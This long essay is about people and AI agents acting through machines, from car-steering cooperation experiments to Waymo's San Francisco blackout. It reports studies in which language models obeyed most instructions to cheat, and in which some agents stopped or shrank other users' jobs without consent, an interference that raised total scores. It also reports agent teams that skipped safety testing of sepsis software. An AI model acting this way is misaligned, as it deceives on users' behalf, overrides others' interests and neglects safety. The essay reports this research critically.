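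In a 2025 follow-up, Shirado and colleagues compared robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs of people. The robot-car results nearly match those of 2023, and the paper cites a plan registered in 2022, so it may reuse some of the same sessions. The new evidence comes from the virtual cars. Pairs took turns in 15.3% of virtual rounds without automatic steering, or 17.3% if they could send messages. They again never took turns when the cars had automatic steering.

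The participants' comments fit the earlier explanation. One participant with automatic steering aimed to earn as much as possible and "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Several who steered for themselves described what "we" did, and one wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it, which is rarely true on a road. The payoffs suggest that if only one car could steer itself, its driver would still do best by going straight. The other driver, expecting the assisted car to swerve, would go straight too and earn 10 to the assisted driver's 7, much as a pedestrian gains from a robotaxi that always gives way. Nobody has tested this with these cars, and a real driver would be much less willing to rely on a last-moment swerve when failure means an injury rather than a lost bonus.

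### Programming a car in advance

A person can also act through a machine by instructing it before a journey starts. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) compared this with driving in social dilemmas, where a choice that suits one person, such as more comfort, conflicts with a collective interest, such as the environment. Participants programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they did when driving.

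The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) describes experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, said the team had expected programming machines to make people more selfish, because some earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that acting through a representative does so. The increase in selfless decisions also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without vehicles.

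De Melo and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more when programming a machine because the immediate reward for a selfish move is less salient to them than to a driver, so they give more weight to the collective interest. If so, the design of the settings screen matters, because showing an owner how many minutes she would save by never letting anyone merge might draw her attention back to the selfish reward. The researchers also found that past experience influenced how people programmed their vehicles, so an owner whom other drivers had often cut off might choose less generous settings.

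*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar result in a different game, where group members contribute to a common goal and risk a shared loss if they contribute too little. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their moves to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, the case most relevant to mixed systems. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people. On the road, a similar mistake could lead drivers to withhold a courtesy that a robotaxi would have returned.

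These volunteers chose the settings themselves. The Army Research Laboratory notes that in practice governments, manufacturers and users may all influence how a vehicle behaves. It also mentions research in which people wanted other people's vehicles to save as many lives as possible but their own to protect the driver. If manufacturers let buyers choose the settings, buyers may therefore make less public-spirited choices than the volunteers did, and altruistic routing faces the same commercial difficulty.

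### Is deciding early what matters?

The steering experiments changed the payoffs, not the time of the decision, so they don't show by themselves that people are considerate when they decide in advance and selfish when they decide in the moment. Drivers in manual cars also decided in the moment, and some of them took turns.

Deciding early might not have revived turn-taking either. Suppose two drivers program cars with automatic steering for all ten rounds, and an automatic swerve costs 1. If both cars always go straight, each driver earns 9 a round, compared with 8 for taking turns. Even a driver who cared about both people's earnings would choose to go straight. If the swerve cost 3, taking turns would earn more, and planning ahead might help the drivers notice this.

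In a better test, some pairs would fix their moves for all ten rounds beforehand while others decided as they drove, and half of each group would have automatic steering. If timing matters more, pairs who decide beforehand should cooperate more, with or without automatic steering. If the payoffs matter more, automatic steering should reduce turn-taking in both groups.

Experiments on dishonesty provide a further check, since people in them also instruct a machine ahead of time. They behave worse.

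### What a vague instruction allows

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls. Each report paid its own number in cents, so a person who truthfully reported the rolls in the experiment earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had software do it. They instructed the software in one of three ways:

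| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the software a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the software | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, people had to enter something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". The dial let them ask for more profit and leave the method to the software. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can benefit from a lie without spelling it out. In a second study, 801 people reported rolls, and those in the three software groups could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first study.

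The percentages exaggerate the difference between the methods. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so people who set it at random would be scored as honest 14% of the time. People who chose at random among the three sets of example data would be scored as honest 33% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, so the scoring can't explain all of the difference.

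The rule-writers decided in advance and had to be explicit, yet they were less honest than people who reported one die roll at a time. Deciding early is therefore not enough to improve behaviour. The comparison with the vehicle dilemmas is imperfect, because false reports took money from the researchers and harmed no other participant.

People may respond to whatever the method of instruction makes prominent, which is consistent with both sets of results. Programming a vehicle made the selfish reward less prominent, and the profit dial made the lie less prominent. A robotaxi company could see a similar effect if it adds a "hurry" setting. Few passengers would tell a car to leave a cyclist only 80 cm, but many might turn a dial towards a faster trip and let the software decide how to save time. The company could instead offer specific choices, such as paying for a quicker route, and keep the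 gap to the cyclist out of the passenger's control.

### Would the machine refuse?

Köbis and colleagues tested whether software would refuse a dishonest request, as a human driver can refuse a passenger's request to run a red light. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, with a financial incentive to comply.

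The large difference between human agents and language models was in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Besides the die task, the researchers ran a task in which people declared earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully across the two tasks, while the language models obeyed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

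The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have all replaced, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do. The remedies may still be useful. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, worked best. This approach is difficult for developers because they would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it.

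The results about people will probably stay relevant for longer. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest that people should always be able to decline to delegate, and that not delegating could be the default.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

When many people delegate, their agents also have to deal with one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this with AI agents, which were language models that can use software tools. The "users" were written requests rather than people, so the results concern the agents' behaviour and not how human cooperation changes.

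In each of 77 scenarios, several users wanted something from a limited shared resource. The researchers compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had an agent. These are the results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when the team's agents could communicate:

| Shared resource | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
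| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents ordered meals or booked trips for a group, and one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. Across the models, the shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams.

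The teams failed in different ways. Many agents working with the computing budget did nothing, and the share that did nothing rose as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with other users' jobs, stopping or shrinking them without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually scored higher, so a designer who looked only at the total score could reward it.

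In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before reading the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 trials with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without the check.

In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another succeeded more often than those that could (81% against 70% in matched trials), probably helped by a shared set of patient notes. The clinic teams improved most when every agent received the same procedure, which included an instruction not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. Success rose to 95%, higher than the shared agent achieved without the procedure. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a shared one, provided someone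 writes a good rule for all of them.

The scores also leave out a reason people might want their own agent. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues assigned a value to each job and measured the total. A shared agent can raise that total by dropping one user's work altogether, and that user may well prefer an agent that argues for her. A drone operator could object for the same reason to a single service that allocates all flight paths, even if it reduced total delay.

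### When safety is nobody's job

The users in those scenarios had competing requests, but agents can also neglect a goal they share. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a trial ran on the same Claude model, and again no human team took part.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis, at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would still bring the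 average cost to $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The researchers attribute it largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data and less likely to fix a danger they found. In a statistical model, adjusting for differences in how often agents tested the system, found dangers and fixed them removed 84% of the gap.

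That analysis doesn't prove that those three behaviours caused the gap. The pattern was also less clear in a second task, building a news recommender. The gap there was only 3 points with Mythos Preview, and differences in testing and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' systems may behave differently.

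Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, the specification alone helped modestly but did not make agents test more.

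A company can appoint such a lead for its own software. Appointing one is harder when the agents belong to different owners, and Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own may not have one. In low-altitude airspace, a regulator could give a service provider authority over every operator's flight plans. At a junction without a signal, two robotaxis from rival companies have no lead, so the traffic rules must determine which one waits.

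## Can human supervisors settle what the specification leaves open?

California drivers must treat a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop, and Waymo's engineers designed its cars to do the same. But a car's software can't always determine whether a signal is dark, so it may request confirmation from remote staff, and the car waits for their answer. Many designs send unclear cases to a person because nobody can specify every case beforehand. This arrangement works only if few cars need an answer at the same time.

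### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The table combines that filing with the city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

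| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation surge, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
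| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars, since the 829 cars averaged nearly two stops each.

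Waymo reasonably cautions that many things can cause a long stop, including ordinary congestion and other people's erratic driving, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop.

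The 96% offers limited reassurance because it measures how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. It would include a car that blocked a lane for half an hour before getting an answer. The regulator had asked about duration, but Waymo's filing gave no figures, and the company's representatives declined to provide them at a city hearing in March 2026.

The city identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The city says its staff were too busy to record everything and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four.

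Emergency workers could call a Waymo hotline when a car was in their way, but it was overloaded too. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in the cars' requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The backup therefore failed at the same time as the main system. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

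### Why the queue grew

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. As a hypothetical example of how such a failure can develop, suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and remote staff can answer 50. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 300/50 = 6 minutes. If demand then falls to 40 a minute, the backlog takes another half hour to clear.

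Waiting cars can also generate requests, because a robotaxi stuck behind another one may ask for help as well. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the power cut. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, warned that poor handling of excess requests can make delays spiral. Suppose each waiting car causes one further request every 20 minutes. A queue of Q cars then grows by 10 + 0.05Q a minute, and after half an hour it contains

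200 × (e^1.5 − 1) ≈ 696 cars

The delay is now 14 minutes, and the queue no longer clears when demand falls to 40. The 696 waiting cars generate about 35 extra requests a minute, so staff receive 75 a minute but can answer only 50. In this model, the queue shrinks by itself only if it is below 200 when demand falls, and it passes 200 after about 14 minutes. A real queue would stop growing once it included every car in the area, but by then stopped cars would fill the street.

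A company can keep its staffing costs low as long as its cars need help at different times. By Hubbard's figures, remote staff helped Waymo's California cars a little over once a minute on average in the third quarter of 2026. If 829 cars each sent one request within the same ten minutes, staff would receive about 83 requests a minute.

For a single car, stopping to ask is a sensible precaution because it delays only a few people and may prevent a crash. But when cars stop at many junctions at once, the traffic behind each can reach back to the previous junction and trap vehicles that otherwise had a clear route, including ambulances. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this. A strict priority order that put certainty at the junction above traffic flow would make the problem worse, because no delay would be long enough to justify going while uncertain.

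A prompt answer can also be wrong. In the Austin school bus case, an agent in Michigan gave the mistaken reply about the bus's signals, according to the NTSB. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff only give advice, which the car can reject. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests advice because its software is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

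### Who is responsible for a joint decision?

The agent in Michigan made an obvious mistake, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often end their inquiry at that point. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

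One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unresolved. Elish sees a similar risk in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges, although other people had designed the system she was supposed to supervise.

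These cases show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does. In San Francisco it fell mostly on the company, perhaps because no single answer from a remote worker had caused the jam. The mayor contacted Waymo directly, and city supervisors questioned its representatives. The Austin case fits Elish's argument better, because Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence. But the office also asked whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information and why the car had followed the advice. An investigator should probably also find out who worded the question put to the agent, and how clearly the agent could see the bus.

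Britain has tried to settle much of this in advance. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while a suitable self-driving feature is engaged. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way it was driven, subject to some exceptions. The law firm SHMA explains that the company behind the vehicle, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how it drives. In other respects the Act still treats the user-in-charge as the driver.

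A robotaxi with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. Penalties for companies include fines and, for serious or repeated violations, suspension of an operator's licence, according to the law firm Ashfords. Shoosmiths, another law firm, notes that a 2018 Act had already made insurers responsible for compensating victims.

This division answers much of Elish's concern about the person in the car, since what she could have done at the last moment is no longer the law's starting point. It may be harder to apply during a handover, when it can be unclear who was in control. For a remote mistake like the one in Austin, the operator's licence gives regulators an organisation to hold to account, but it doesn't prevent the operator from blaming its own employee. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, so courts have had little chance to test the division.

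### More staff or more discretion?

Hiring more remote staff is the most obvious remedy for a backlog. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, 83 requests a minute would keep 42 people busy, while California's ordinary load of about 1.2 requests a minute would occupy less than one person on average. Staff hired for a city-wide emergency would therefore be idle most of the time, unless the company could call in trained people from other work within minutes. They also couldn't help if cars lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals.

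Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rule should prevent another 53-minute call, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for advice.

Waymo's main fix was to have its cars request confirmation less often. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was updating them to suit its current scale. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have better grounds to rely on their cameras when a signal appears dark. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 has lost power, and that a car's cameras miss a working light on one approach in 1,000. When the cameras detect no light, the signal is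 really dark only about 9% of the time, so requesting confirmation makes sense. In a marked region where 90% of signals are dark, the same reading is correct more than 99.9% of the time, and the car can safely treat the junction as a four-way stop.

The mark must be removed when the power returns, or the cars will keep acting on a reading that has gone back to being usually wrong. Giving the cars more discretion also means that any mistake spreads across the fleet, as happened with the software change that led to the first school bus violations.

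### Detecting trouble across the fleet

Somebody has to notice the blackout before marking a region. Waymo says a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert so staff can act sooner. In the model above, acting within 14 minutes would keep the queue small enough to clear by itself once demand fell. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

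Detection also lets staff answer requests in a better order. If one robotaxi is blocking five others, answering its request first may free all six, whereas starting with the oldest request may mean helping a car that is still blocked. Smith points out that this is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems.

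But an alert about dead signals won't detect other kinds of trouble. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state that manual overrides for public safety workers had reportedly not worked as designed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars caused jams on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service.

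These later incidents weaken the position Waymo took in January, even though overloaded remote staff may have played no part in them. Waymo had told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules, because the company had already identified improvements. The city had asked for compulsory emergency plans, tested in joint exercises and scaled to the size of the fleet. The case for that request is stronger after July, because an exercise can test how a company handles emergencies its engineers haven't already addressed.

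### Limiting the fleet

A regulator can also reduce the number of cars that might need help. In the invented example, removing a quarter of the cars would cut requests from 60 to 45 a minute, so staff could keep up. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. So when cars run by Waymo's former rival Cruise blocked streets in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced powers to limit fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather.

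A permanent cut would lose rides every day to prevent a rare jam. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions during major events could be a short-term solution, but that hospital staff and night workers still need to travel. Narrower limits lose fewer rides. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after cars repeatedly entered construction zones. That ban targets a known weakness and leaves the cars on city streets. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo also agreed to pause its San Francisco service before a forecast storm later that month. A pause like this can't be scheduled ahead of a substation fire, because nobody forecasts one.

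A limit may come too late once a jam has formed. Local emergency officials can now order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, but a car stuck in traffic can't get out. On 20 December, the city sent companies two messages telling them to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew.

To set a sensible limit, a regulator needs to know how often many cars stop together. Companies must now report "immobilizations" to the DMV and say whether several of their vehicles were involved at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane while waiting for advice and then drives on doesn't count, so these reports would omit at least 1,530 of the 1,593 stops. The utilities commission collects figures on two-minute stops, but Waymo normally claims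 they are confidential, and San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims.
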